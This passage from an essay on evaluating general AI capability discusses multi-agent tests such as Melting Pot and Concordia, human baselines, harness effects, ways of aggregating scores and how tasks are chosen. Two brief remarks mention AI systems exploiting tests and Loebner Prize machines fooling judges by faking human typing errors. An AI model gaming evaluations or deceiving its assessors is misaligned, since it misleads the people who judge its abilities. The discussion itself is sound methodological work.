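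*Dynamics-Aware Meta-Imitation for Generalization to Unseen Robotic Manipulation* (2026) shows that a learning curve from one set of tasks may not predict how much practice a robot needs for another. On five new simulated tasks, a system's success rate was 7.8% before any adjustments to its weights and 54.7% after 100 adjustments, and it levelled off at around 56% after 200. On a real robot, the system pushed a cube correctly in all ten attempts after 100 adjustments but stacked cubes in only one of ten, and 200 further adjustments made no difference. The real and simulated tasks were different, so the results aren't directly comparable.

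Letting the model control a standard real robot is probably the most informative option, and a simulation is a cheaper substitute. The report should say which scores come from simulation. How a missing score should affect the total is a separate question about combining domains.

### Joining a group with unfamiliar customs

Social tasks need other players, and examiners can use software partners whose behaviour they know. Suppose five simulated villagers share a fishing lake. Whoever caught the most fish yesterday chooses a spot last today, and the villagers refuse to trade with anyone who breaks this custom. A system joins them for 20 days without being told about the custom. In the assessment, it spends 20 days with five new villagers who follow the same custom. For the transfer task, it moves to a second village, where whoever caught the most must give two fish to whoever caught the least.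 For comparison, a fresh copy of the system goes straight to the second village.

The practised system should do better there if it has learned to look for rules about sharing. It may do worse than the fresh copy if it keeps following the old custom. The examiners should record the villagers' catch as well as the system's, since a system could catch a lot of fish by ruining everyone else's fishing.

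The two best-known tests of this kind, Melting Pot and Concordia, concentrate on unfamiliar partners and do not include a short, measured learning phase.

### Melting Pot

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced a set of small video-game worlds for groups of 2 to 16 players. In one world, Clean Up, players earn rewards by picking berries, but the berries stop growing if nobody cleans the river. Every player benefits from a clean river but would prefer someone else to clean it.

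Developers of a learning system can train a group of agents in each world for as long as they like. The examiners then put some of these agents in the same world with partners they have never met. The agents may react to their partners but can't train further. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) explains that the test uses a familiar world to isolate how well agents deal with unfamiliar individuals.

The original version had 21 worlds and about 85 test scenarios of three types. In the first, the tested agents are the majority and have to keep their group working when a few strangers join. In the second, they are visitors and have to fit in with the strangers' conventions. In the third, all the agents are copies of a single agent, to test what would happen if everyone behaved as it does.

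Leibo and colleagues trained several types of agent for a billion steps in each world. Many did well with their training partners but badly with strangers. In a game where two players gain most by hunting a stag together, some agents that shared their rewards in training learned only to cooperate. They scored about as well as selfish agents in training, but uncooperative partners exploited them in the test, and their scores fell close to those of an agent acting at random.

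Selfish agents did better overall, but in Clean Up, only agents that had shared rewards learned to play significantly better than at random. Partners of these agents also tended to earn more. The main Melting Pot score doesn't include this benefit, because it counts only the rewards of the agents under test.

A later contest showed that a high score doesn't always require social ability. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that 23 teams entered and that the organisers tested their agents on 51 scenarios the teams hadn't seen. The winner used hand-written rules for particular worlds. The top entries were more likely to do well in scenarios that didn't require cooperation, and some lower-scoring agents seemed to be better cooperators. Because the partners were secret, the teams couldn't prepare for specific individuals, but they could still prepare for the worlds.

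### The Concordia contest

The Concordia contest of 2024 applied the same idea to language agents. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, describe five kinds of situation: haggling over fruit, choosing a pub with friends, deciding whether to join a strike, negotiating an alliance between two villages, and playing social games on a reality show. Agents speak and act freely in ordinary language, and another language model decides what happens as a result.

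Every agent ran on the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so a richer team couldn't win by using a stronger one. The teams wrote only the harness and had two months to try their agents in public scenarios. The organisers then tested the agents in 14 new scenarios, with different places, times, partners and numbers of players.

Twenty-five teams submitted a final agent. The average score was 0.43 out of a possible 1, and only five agents did significantly better than the organisers' simple "rational agent". Scores tended to be 10 to 20 percentage points lower in situations that required skills such as persuasion, negotiation or following conventions. Several teams reported that their agents had done much better in the public scenarios, which suggests that the teams had fitted them too closely to those scenarios. Gemma 2 is now an old and weak model, so the scores are a poor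 guide to what current agents can do.

### How the choice of partners changes the score

After the main Concordia test, the organisers had the five best agents and the rational agent play against each other. The table shows their Elo ratings, which are based on wins and losses and are also common in chess.

| Agent | Rating and rank in the main test | Rating and rank in the final |
|---|---|---|
| Megamind | 1588 (1st) | 1433 (6th) |
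| Fluffyagent | 1577 (2nd) | 1538 (2nd) |
| Super agent | 1566 (3rd) | 1476 (4th) |
| Cgcal | 1564 (4th) | 1561 (1st) |
| Loss aversion agent | 1562 (5th) | 1533 (3rd) |
| Rational agent | 1477 (16th) | 1459 (5th) |

Megamind, the best agent in the main test, came last in the final, and Cgcal, the fourth-best, came first. Chance may explain part of this. The top five were so close in the main test that, on the usual Elo scale, the first would be expected to beat the fifth only about 54% of the time. The ranking method also matters, since three other methods put Megamind fourth in the final. But all three also put Cgcal first, so the change of partners probably did affect the order.

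For example, suppose a trusting agent earns 9 points with a cooperative partner and 1 with a selfish one, while a cautious agent earns 6 with either. If 80% of the partners are cooperative, the trusting agent averages 7.4 points and wins. If only half are, it averages 5 and loses. The ranking depends on the mix of partners, and neither mix is obviously the right one.

Testing every agent with the same partners makes the comparison fair, but the result still depends on which partners the examiners picked. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) tests every method in a cooking game with the same 12 partners, each with its own preferences. Examiners with a panel like that could publish a separate score for each type of partner, such as cooperative, selfish or stubborn, so that readers could judge the agent by the partners they expect it to meet.

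The partners should include people if the agent will work with people. Human partners are harder to standardise because they learn during the test and may treat a machine differently from a person. Examiners could give each person only one session, randomly assign them to the practised system or the fresh copy, and use enough people that a few unusually generous partners don't determine the result.

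## How should machines be compared with people, and scores be combined?

In every domain, how good a machine's score seems depends on the people it is compared with. A machine that wins 60 games in 100 seems weak if most people win 80 and strong if most win 40. In a social task, the people the machine meets can also change the score itself.

In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much a human baseline depends on the test conditions. They asked people questions about images from ten existing benchmarks. People answered 67% correctly when they saw each image for 80 milliseconds and then read the question, and 81% when they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. Of 20 AI models tested on the same questions, 13 beat the first human score but only 6 beat the second. Kang and colleagues also checked 101 reports that introduced benchmarks of this kind.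 About half gave no human score, and only one mentioned a time limit for its human participants.

### What should be equal?

Burnell and colleagues propose giving people the same instructions, examples, answer format and tools as the machine. Time, attempts and motivation matter too. Some differences remain even when examiners match all of these.

| Condition | How to match it | What still differs |
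|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Same wording and examples | The wording may suit one kind of test-taker better |
| Format | Same answer options and scoring | People see a page or a picture, while a model receives it as codes |
| Tools | Same notes, calculator or search engine | People may need time to get used to a tool |
| Time | Same limit, or time reported with the score | People act in real time, while many models act in turns |
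| Attempts | Same number, and the same rule for which one counts | A machine can restart with no memory of earlier attempts |
| Motivation | Pay for good work and check attention | People get bored or tired |

*GAIN* (2026), a test of workplace decisions, shows how closely examiners can match the instructions for people and models. Both got the same text, and the only difference was that people clicked a button while the models wrote their choice in a structured format. The test also included dummy questions that told people which answer to pick, to catch anyone who wasn't reading.

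The number of answer options can greatly affect human accuracy. In most of their experiment, Kang and colleagues offered two possible answers to each question. When they restored the original two to five options on some questions, human accuracy fell by 16 to 21 points. A model that has five options should therefore not be compared with people who had two.

Identical conditions can also put one side at a disadvantage. On V\*, a benchmark that asks about small details in large pictures, the published human score is 99%. Kang and colleagues' participants never scored above 61%, probably because many of the details were too small to see on a fixed-size display. Kang and colleagues recommend letting people zoom in on such pictures or stating that the display limited their score.

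A comparison can mislead if people and machines get different numbers of attempts, which is easy to overlook. Suppose each person has a 40% chance of solving a task. If five people try it and the examiners count only the best result, the human success rate is 92%. A machine with the same 40% chance and one attempt would look much worse, although it is as good as each person.

Timing can't always be the same for people and machines. In AutumnBench, people watched a world that kept moving, while models had to choose to wait. Pausing the world after each human move would make the conditions more alike, but would remove the time pressure people normally face. Examiners could test people on both versions and see how much the score changes. Burnell and colleagues recommend measuring speed in any case, since a system that fixes a software bug in one minute is more useful than one that needs six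 hours.

### A model alone or a whole system?

Examiners can try to test a language model by itself or test it together with its harness. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, because companies often don't disclose how their systems work and the parts may be impossible to separate. A score for the bare model would also be a poor guide to how the product performs. They add that the human brain, too, consists of different but interconnected systems.

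They also accept the awkward result that the same model counts as more intelligent if a better harness raises its score, much as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures. When a system searches the internet for the date of a battle, the question tests its ability to search rather than its memory of history. Giving people the same search engine makes the comparison fairer, but the test then measures how well both people and machines search.

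The case for isolating the model is that people often want to know which model is better, regardless of the software it runs in (its harness). *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) found that current tests rank complete systems with a reliability of 0.94 to 0.99, but rank the models behind them with a reliability of only 0.15 to 0.84, depending on the benchmark. Even infinitely many more tasks of the same kind would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.10, because the remaining uncertainty comes from having tried too few harnesses.

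Researchers disagree about how much the harness matters. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on a programming test with one harness and 55.4% with another. But Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, note that most such comparisons rest on single runs. They ran seven models in three popular harnesses and repeated many of the runs unchanged. On 45 hard programming tasks, switching the harness changed the result on about 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same system. No harness was best for every model, though a few combinations stood out. One harness scored 8 to 9 points below the others with one model and 14 points above one of them with another.

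*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) likewise found that, across many benchmarks, the choice of model changed scores about five times as much as the choice of harness. These studies mostly concern tasks that a system finishes in one session. The harness probably matters more in a test of learning, because it can determine what the system keeps from its practice, as it did in ARC-AGI-3. Testers who want to make a claim about the model should therefore try several harnesses.

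### Which people?

"Human level" needs a reference group. Suppose ten adults learn the stone-trapping game and then play 100 games each under the changed rule. They win 10, 20, 25, 35, 40, 50, 55, 65, 75 and 85 games, and a machine wins 60. The people who won 10 and 25 did not finish upper secondary school. The five best played all their games, while the other five gave up early and forfeited their remaining games. The two who won 65 and 75 had ten extra hours of coaching, and the one who won 85 plays board games professionally.

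| Reference group | Average wins | Machine's result | Share of the group it beats |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten adults | 46 | Above | 70% |
| Adults with upper secondary education | 53 | Above | 63% |
| People who played all their games | 66 | Below | 40% |
| Trained learners | 70 | Below | 0% |
| Expert | 85 | Below | 0% |

Ten people are far too few for a baseline, but even with a larger sample, no single comparison group suits every purpose. The average of all adults shows how the machine compares with the public, including people who were never taught anything similar. Burnell and colleagues prefer a representative sample of adults with upper secondary education because many abilities that matter in real life develop fully only in adulthood and through schooling. Counting only people who finish, as ARC-AGI-3 does for each level, reduces the effect of people who gave up, but it also excludes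 people who tried hard and failed.

For a score that measures learning, the most natural comparison is with people who had the same learning phase as the machine. Experts are a better comparison for judging whether a machine could do a specialist's job. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose and interpret experiments, recruited 24 researchers with relevant experience and paid them to read about the field for 4 to 16 hours before they started. They had the same time and computing power as the machine, and the same AI model to write their code. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best result became the baseline, which made an already demanding standard harder to meet.

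Some tests compare machines with an idealized person rather than a group of real people. In *A Definition of AGI*, a score of 100% represents someone who has mastered every ability on the list. Many well-educated adults would probably score lower.

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, want to replace convenient samples, such as graduate students and online workers, with the whole world's population. They would express the difficulty of a task as

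L = −log_B(p)

where p is the share of the world's people who could do it and B is the base of the scale. With a base of 10, a task that one person in 10 can do is at level 1, and a task that one in 100 can do is at level 2. Scores for reasoning, attention and knowledge could then share one scale.

Nobody has tested a sample of the whole world's population, so Romero and colleagues asked language models to estimate p from the results of smaller groups. They checked the method by having the models predict a full sample's results from those of one subgroup, such as women or younger people. The predictions were off by an average of 3 to 4 percentage points on a public reasoning test and 12 to 16 on an international school test of mathematics and science. The second error is large, and predicting results for people who haven't been tested is likely to be harder still.

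Readers need to know who was in any human comparison group. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, calls for the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they had, and any differences between their test and the machine's.

### Percentile profiles and repeated runs

The last column of the table gives the machine's percentile, the share of the group that it beats. Burnell and colleagues propose calculating a percentile for each of their ten faculties and showing the results as a profile. A system below the human median in any faculty would probably struggle with some real tasks. A system above the median in all ten would match at least half of the sample in each faculty, and one at the 99th percentile in all ten would match nearly everyone in each.

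If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. The real share is higher because people who do well in one faculty tend to do well in others, but many people widely considered intelligent would still not meet this standard. A machine can therefore fall short of it and still be as versatile as a typical person.

Percentiles also hide the size of differences. A machine that wins 56 games and one that wins 64 both outscore seven of the ten players, so they get the same percentile. The profile should include the original scores too.

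Both kinds of score need a margin of error. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts by AI systems at software repairs. A system's score differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. If the board-game machine's result could be 6 wins higher or lower, it beats between 60% and 80% of the ten players. Results on a single task can vary much more. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI can use business software, one model scored 0.80 on a task in one run and 0.10 in another.

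Small improvements therefore take many runs to confirm. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Bjarnason and colleagues, 2026) estimates that detecting a 2-point gain takes about 9 runs and a 1-point gain about 36. Detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many runs because chance error shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs.

Repeated runs don't make up for poor tasks. Burnell and colleagues list two other sources of uncertainty: tasks that are badly written or too similar, and tasks that don't isolate the faculty they are meant to measure. Using more varied tasks reduces part of this uncertainty. Hardy and colleagues estimate that spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability of a general ranking of models from 0.44 to 0.75.

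### What an average hides

Many people will still want a single number, and the usual choice is the arithmetic mean. It lets strengths make up for any weakness. A system that scores 90 on nine abilities and 0 on the tenth averages 81, the same as a system that scores 81 on all ten.

The geometric mean multiplies the *n* scores and takes the *n*th root, so a single zero makes the combined score zero. The harmonic mean divides the number of scores by the sum of their reciprocals and penalises low scores even more.

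| Scores | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten scores of 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| Nine scores of 90 and one of 10 | 82 | 72 | 50 |
| Nine scores of 90 and one of 0 | 81 | 0 | 0 |

The geometric mean is very sensitive to changes in scores near zero. *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* (2026), which reviews similar problems in measuring wellbeing, notes that this mean acts as a veto only when a score is exactly zero. If the system with nine 90s raises its worst score from 0 to 1, its geometric mean jumps from 0 to 57.

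Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposed a compromise for the AGI Score, the average of ten abilities described earlier. All three means belong to one family:

M_p = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s_n^p) ÷ n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s_n are the scores, and p sets how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. The arithmetic mean has p = 1 and the harmonic mean has p = −1. The geometric mean is the value that the formula approaches as p gets close to 0. Fourati's measure is the average of M_p over all values of p from −1 to 1:

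coherence score = ½ ∫ M_p dp, from p = −1 to p = 1

The table shows the effect on the published scores. Fourati used the earlier total of 58% for GPT-5.

| Model | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Coherence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 16% | 0% | 24% |

GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories, so its geometric mean should also be zero. It is 16% because Fourati replaced every zero with one millionth of the full score to keep the formula from breaking down. Replacing zeros with 1% instead would give GPT-5 a geometric mean of 39% and a coherence score of about 36%. A test with a limited number of tasks can't distinguish an ability of 1% from one of a millionth, so the coherence score is much less precise than it looks.

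Fourati's main argument is still reasonable. Abilities depend on each other, so a system that can't remember what happened yesterday will be bad at many jobs however much mathematics it knows. He also points out that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, which were between 10% and 18%. This is weak support, because the percentages measure different things and could be close by coincidence. Fourati recommends reporting the arithmetic mean alongside his measure, and says no single number can fully capture general intelligence.

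### Weights, missing scores and the case for no total

Any average also needs weights. The AGI Score weights its ten abilities equally to reward breadth. Equal weights are simple and stop testers from favouring whatever their preferred system does best, but how much each area counts then depends on how the designer divides the list. Three of the ten abilities are kinds of memory, so memory counts for 30% of the total. If the designer had combined those three into one, leaving eight abilities, memory would have counted for 12.5%.

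Instead of weighting all domains equally, testers can give more weight to the ones that matter more. Suppose one system scores 90 in science and 40 in sport, and another scores 60 and 80. With equal weights, the second wins by 70 to 65. If science counts three times as much as sport, the first wins by 77.5 to 65. A laboratory might sensibly choose those weights, and a sports club might choose the opposite ones. For a general claim about intelligence, no obvious user's needs should decide the weights. Testers could publish the separate scores and let readers apply their own weights, or check whether the ranking stays the same across a range of reasonable weights.

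Missing scores also make averages uncertain. If a system scores 90 in nine domains and the examiners could not test it in sport, leaving sport out gives an average of 90 and counting it as zero gives 81. The system could have scored anywhere from 0 to 100 in sport, so its true average is between 81 and 91. Reporting that range is more honest than picking either number.

Some testers don't combine scores into a total. The OECD rates AI on nine separate scales, including language, creativity, social interaction and manipulation, each with five levels. The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* suggests that reaching level 5 on all nine could serve as a benchmark for human-level general intelligence. It also notes that some scales compare AI with average people and others with experts. Adding up levels across these scales would therefore make little sense.

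If scores don't share a scale, testers can combine rankings instead. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) reviews methods that treat each test as a voter. One of them, the Borda count, gives a system points for its place in each test and adds them up. This avoids comparing unlike scores, but it ignores how far apart the systems' scores are. The review also cites work by Zhang and Hardt, who found a trade-off between diversity and stability: the more the tests' rankings differ, the more easily an irrelevant change can alter the overall ranking.

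The strongest reason to publish the separate scores is that people need them for later decisions. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that a report should keep whatever detail its readers' conclusions will require, because an average can make very different systems look the same. *A Definition of AGI* similarly warns that a system could score 90% on its overall measure with no long-term memory storage, which would amount to a form of amnesia, and it recommends always reporting the profile of separate scores.

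### Learning, assessment and transfer side by side

A battery with learning phases produces at least three scores per domain, which measure different things. The table shows invented results for one system, with typical human results in brackets. The assessment score is out of 100. The learning gain is the improvement since the pre-test. The transfer gain is how much better the system does on the transfer task than a copy of it that skipped the learning phase. For people, the comparison is with a group that skipped that phase.

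| Domain | Assessment score | Learning gain | Transfer gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 85 (60) | 50 (35) | 26 (20) |
| Language | 88 (55) | 12 (40) | 3 (18) |
| Art | 74 (70) | 31 (25) | 22 (15) |
| Sport | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Social tasks | 61 (65) | 35 (20) | −4 (12) |

The system's best assessment score is in language, but it scored 76 there before practice, so the result is weak evidence of its ability to learn. In social tasks, it learned more than people did during practice, but then did slightly worse in a new group than a copy that hadn't practised. Someone who needs a translator today can rely on the first column, but the last column is more relevant to a team that often changes how it works.

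Adding the three columns together would count the learning gain twice, because the assessment score already includes it. For a short summary, the testers can average each column separately, which gives 77 for assessment, 32 for learning and 12 for transfer. They should state that these averages cover four of the five domains. They should also give the range over repeated runs, since a transfer gain of −4 could easily be due to chance.

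## Do experts choose the right tasks?

Averages like these summarise how a system did on the tasks in a battery. Most readers want to know how it would do on all the tasks that the battery leaves out. To get from one to the other, they have to assume that:

- general intelligence covers a definable range of tasks
- the experts who built the battery know that range
- the tasks they chose represent it

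Test designers have no list of all tasks, and they rarely pick tasks at random. A polling firm can estimate what millions of voters think from a thousand interviews because it picks names at random from something close to a full list of voters.

A biased sample of tasks can be more misleading than a small one. Suppose half of the 1,000 tasks in the range are easy to score, and a system can learn 80% of those but only 20% of the rest. It can learn half of the whole range, but experts who choose only easily scored tasks will put the figure at about 80%. Choosing 400 of these tasks instead of 40 will make the experts more confident in their estimate without correcting the bias.

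### Can a finite test stand for everything?

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that no benchmark can measure general ability. The title comes from a 1974 Sesame Street book about a museum that claims to contain everything in the world. The museum has a Carrot Room, a Tall Hall, and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. Raji and colleagues think that adding tasks to a "general" benchmark, like adding rooms to the museum, would not fix it, because every dataset reflects the particular people, places and purposes behind it.

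One of their examples is GLUE, a set of tests from 2018 that its designers presented as an evaluation of general language understanding. The designers informally asked colleagues for ideas and got 30 proposals. They dropped some because of licensing problems or awkward formats, and others because existing systems already did too well on them. The eight or nine remaining tasks were all in English and all involved classifying single sentences or pairs of sentences. Another example is ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In its 2011 version, 45% of the images came from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India.

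A small set of tasks can represent a much larger one, as an opinion poll represents a population, if people know what it is a sample of and how it was drawn. GLUE and ImageNet did not meet this condition, which is a more serious objection than their being finite. Raji and colleagues call such collections "samples of convenience" and say that a real test of general ability would use tasks chosen systematically or on the basis of a theory.

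Designers can also respond by narrowing the range of tasks. Chollet limited it to tasks that matter to people. *A Definition of AGI* leaves out specialised professional know-how. It also leaves out physical skills, because it aims to measure the mind rather than the quality of a machine's sensors and motors. A narrower range is easier to describe but supports only a narrower conclusion. For example, a system could score 100% on that definition and be unable to learn to ride a bicycle.

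Raji and colleagues would narrow the claims much further and use benchmarks only for concrete, well-defined tasks. A test with an invented language would then show only that a system can learn a small grammar from a few dozen sentences. This is the safest position, but it leaves open how broadly a system can learn.

### Disputes about the CHC model

Designers could use a theory of mental abilities to work out what the range contains, and they usually choose the CHC model. *A Definition of AGI* calls it the most empirically validated model of human intelligence and notes that almost all the major individually administered intelligence tests have moved towards it since the late 1990s. This shift supports the model less than it seems to, because a test built to fit a model will tend to produce results that fit it.

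*A Definition of AGI* also cites work on the model's limitations. Some psychologists say the model does little to explain the abilities it lists, makes no testable predictions, and is too closely tied to one commercial test, the Woodcock-Johnson.

Two further problems come from factor analysis, the method behind the model. It can only group tests that people have already taken, so it can't reveal an ability that nobody has thought to test. It also depends on differences between people. Almost every healthy adult can keep working towards the same goal for a whole morning, so a test of this ability would show few differences, and the analysis might not identify the ability even though a machine could lack it.

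The method also misses abilities that no person has. A machine might read 10,000 contracts in an afternoon and find the two that contradict each other, or divide a job among 500 copies of itself, but no human test includes such tasks. The score can still show whether a machine can do what people can do, but it could mislead anyone who uses it to judge how powerful a system is, because two machines with the same score could differ greatly in the abilities people lack.

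McPherson (2021), in *The case for psychometric artificial general intelligence*, accepts that tests built around one typical human task are biased towards humanlike intelligence. He thinks a battery of tests can avoid this because its designers can state what prior knowledge they assume and choose tasks that don't favour one kind of test-taker. He considers mathematical tasks especially suitable. They would reduce the bias, but a battery made only of them would not test ability in art, sport or social life.

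The CHC model can still be useful as a checklist. Simpson and Twardy used it this way and found that the Cognitive Decathlon had no reading or arithmetic. A checklist can expose gaps like these even if the theory behind it is wrong, but it can't show that no gaps remain.

### What experts tend to choose

Experts' choices also reflect prestige and convenience. Chess became a symbol of national achievement during the Cold War and a favourite test of AI. According to Raji and colleagues, this led researchers in the 1960s to concentrate on methods for searching through possible moves and neglect other problems. They also quote the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who complained in 2012 that huge numbers of researchers had competed to classify irises and mushrooms, for which datasets were easy to get, with no visible effect on botany or mycology.

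Designers also prefer tasks that are easy to score, which is one reason batteries contain so little art. And they prefer tasks that current systems do badly on, as GLUE's designers did, because a test that every system passes can't rank them. Developers can train a system more easily on tasks that software can score, so a battery full of them will probably make machines look better than they are. Choosing tasks because machines fail them makes machines look worse than they are, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

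Opinions about a task can also change once a machine succeeds at it. McPherson warns that researchers may later "downgrade" tasks that now seem to require general intelligence. *Improving AGI Evaluation* (Hawkins, 2025) describes the same pattern and adds that researchers often change their minds after learning how a system exploited the test.

Experts are sometimes right to downgrade a task after a machine masters it. Deep Blue could do nothing except play chess, so playing chess well doesn't require general intelligence. But if researchers downgrade every task as soon as a machine can do it, no machine can ever pass. A transfer task helps to show whether downgrading is justified. If a system that has mastered a game adapts to a changed rule as well as people do, the experts need a better reason to drop the game than the fact that a machine has learned it. They can avoid suspicion by writing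 down before the test which results would lead them to drop a task.

### Lessons from test batteries for animals

Psychologists who study animals have a similar problem, because they design tests for minds unlike their own. They have given batteries of tasks to apes, dogs, mice, birds and many other animals, often to find out whether an animal that does well on one task tends to do well on the rest. If so, they may describe the pattern as a single general factor. These batteries could still be improved in their task design, the domains they cover and the choice of species.

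van Horik, Langley and colleagues (2018), in *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks*, show how much can depend on the choice of tasks. They gave nine tasks to 31 young pheasants that they had raised in identical conditions. The birds had to learn which of two colours marked a hidden mealworm, for example, and then cope when the colours swapped roles. With all nine tasks, the researchers found no significant general factor. They then repeated the analysis with every possible set of six tasks. Of the 84 sets, 14 produced a significant factor, which explained between 28% and 35% of the differences in performance.

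A team that happened to choose one of those 14 sets could have reported evidence of general intelligence in pheasants. Chance alone would produce only about four significant sets out of 84, so some of the tasks may have something in common. But van Horik and colleagues found nothing that a broad range of tasks shared.

Völter, Tinklenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Comparative psychometrics*, compare two studies that gave chimpanzees versions of the same battery. In the first, with 106 chimpanzees, some social tasks were grouped with some physical ones. In the second, with 99, the social tasks formed their own group. The second study left out two of the 15 tasks and used a different statistical method, and either change could explain the different results. Völter and colleagues add that designers of animal batteries often say little about why they chose their tasks, especially when looking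 for a general factor.

#### Tasks that don't measure what experts expect

Experts can also be wrong about what a task measures. Psychologists use two popular tasks to test whether an animal can hold back an impulse. In one, the animal repeatedly sees food hidden under one cup and then sees it hidden under another, so it has to resist reaching for the first. In the other, the food is inside a transparent tube, and the animal has to go to the open end instead of bumping into the side.

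If both tasks measure the same ability, an animal that does well on one should tend to do well on the other. Völter and colleagues checked this with existing results for 192 animals from 15 species and found no significant link. If anything, the animals that passed the cup task did slightly worse on the tube task. However, each animal had only one attempt at the cup task, which makes it a crude measure. *Great ape cognition is structured by stable cognitive abilities* also notes that imprecise measurement may explain why scores on different tasks in animal test batteries are barely related. Whatever the cause, the experts' label did not guarantee that scores on the two tasks would be related.

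Conversely, tasks can seem related only because they share a format. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* reports a common structure across a battery of tasks, but every task used a touchscreen and a food reward. The birds that did well may simply have been hungrier or better at pecking a screen. A battery for machines has the same weakness if every task arrives as text through the same harness. A system could then seem good at science, language and social life only because it handles that format well.

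*Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* (Schubiger, Fichtel and Burkart, 2020) gives examples of how small details of a test can hide an animal's ability. Most male marmosets can't tell red from green, so a memory test with red and green cups would partly test their color vision. Chimpanzees are better at working out where food is hidden when a person competes with them for it than when the person tries to help, so a designer who tried only the helpful version would underestimate them.

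Völter and colleagues recommend three checks before drawing conclusions from a test battery. Researchers should confirm that test-takers make the kinds of mistakes that the supposed ability predicts, and that their results stay similar when the test is repeated. They should then include several tasks for each of several abilities, to see whether scores on tasks meant to measure the same ability correlate more with each other than with scores on the other tasks. Repeating a test is much easier with machines than with chimpanzees. The last check is harder because it needs many different test-takers, and many AI models are closely related.

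### Sampling games that people have made

Other ways of choosing tasks give experts less control. Ying, Truong and colleagues (*AI GAMESTORE*, 2026) propose testing machines on a sample of all the games that people have made, or could make, for other people to enjoy. They argue that people play partly to prepare for real life, so games require, in simplified form, most of the skills people need. Researchers can also draw on lists of existing games, which they can't do for "all tasks".

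The researchers started with the top 100 games in five categories of Apple's App Store in each of 15 countries, and added 500 games from the computer game shop Steam. They kept games with at least 10,000 reviews and an average rating above 4.5 out of 5. They then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to filter for games that a player could try within a few minutes, that could be rewritten as simple web games with a numerical score, and that, unlike poker, did not need specialised knowledge. This left 100 games.

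Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a new version of each game. Software tested it for bugs, and then one of the researchers played it and asked for changes, usually in four or five rounds. The process took about half an hour per game. Three people then rated how much each game required of seven abilities, such as memory, planning and social reasoning. Only 10% of the games are public.

In the experiment, 106 people each played ten games for two minutes. Seven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, played all 100 games three times. The models were too slow to play in real time, so each game paused every second while the model chose its next moves and updated its notes. The best model scored 8.5% of the human median, and all seven took more than ten times as long as people. The models did worst on games that required memory, planning or working out how the game's world behaves.

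The 8.5% is a geometric mean, which very low scores lower sharply, and the researchers counted any score below 1% as 1%. A model that reached 27% of the human median on 65 games and failed completely at the other 35 would average about 8.5%. If the minimum were 0.1% instead, the same model would average less than 4%. The size of the gap therefore depends partly on an arbitrary choice of minimum, though every model was clearly far behind. These models are also old now, and newer ones would probably do much better, as they did on ARC-AGI-3.

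This method replaces some of the experts' judgement with that of game developers and players, who decide what exists and what becomes popular. But Ying and colleagues still chose the shops and the filters, a language model applied some of those filters, and the researchers decided when each new version was good enough. The filters also bring back a familiar bias by removing long games and games without a clear score. Most of the 100 games are casual, and the researchers say the set covers only a small part of the intended range. Even a perfect sample of games would probably leave out tasks that are useful but not fun, such as checking a tax return.

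### A judge with a secret task

The AI researcher Andrew Ng would let a judge choose the tasks. *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (Ng, 2026) proposes a "Turing-AGI Test" in which the judge designs a work experience lasting several days and keeps it secret beforehand. The test-taker, either a machine or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access and ordinary software such as a browser and Zoom. The judge might have the test-taker train as a call-centre operator and then take calls, with feedback throughout. The machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled person.

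Ng's test includes a learning phase, and the secrecy stops developers from preparing for a particular set of questions. But the result depends on the judge, who chooses the job, designs the training and decides what counts as good work. Judgement can go wrong, as Ng describes in the Loebner Prize, a contest based on the original Turing test, where imitating human typing errors helped machines to fool the judges.

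One experience is also a very small sample. A system that could handle 60% of the experiences judges might think of would have a 60% chance of passing a single test, but only about an 8% chance of passing all five if five were chosen independently. Several judges from different occupations would be much better than one. They would still cover only work that people can do remotely, so the test would leave out most sport and many skilled trades.

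### Competence in whole jobs

Nils Nilsson's Employment Test, which McPherson describes, measures the percentage of all human jobs that machines can do successfully. Governments publish detailed lists of occupations, which give test designers something close to the polling firm's list. Designers could pick 50 occupations at random, so that their own preferences wouldn't affect the selection.

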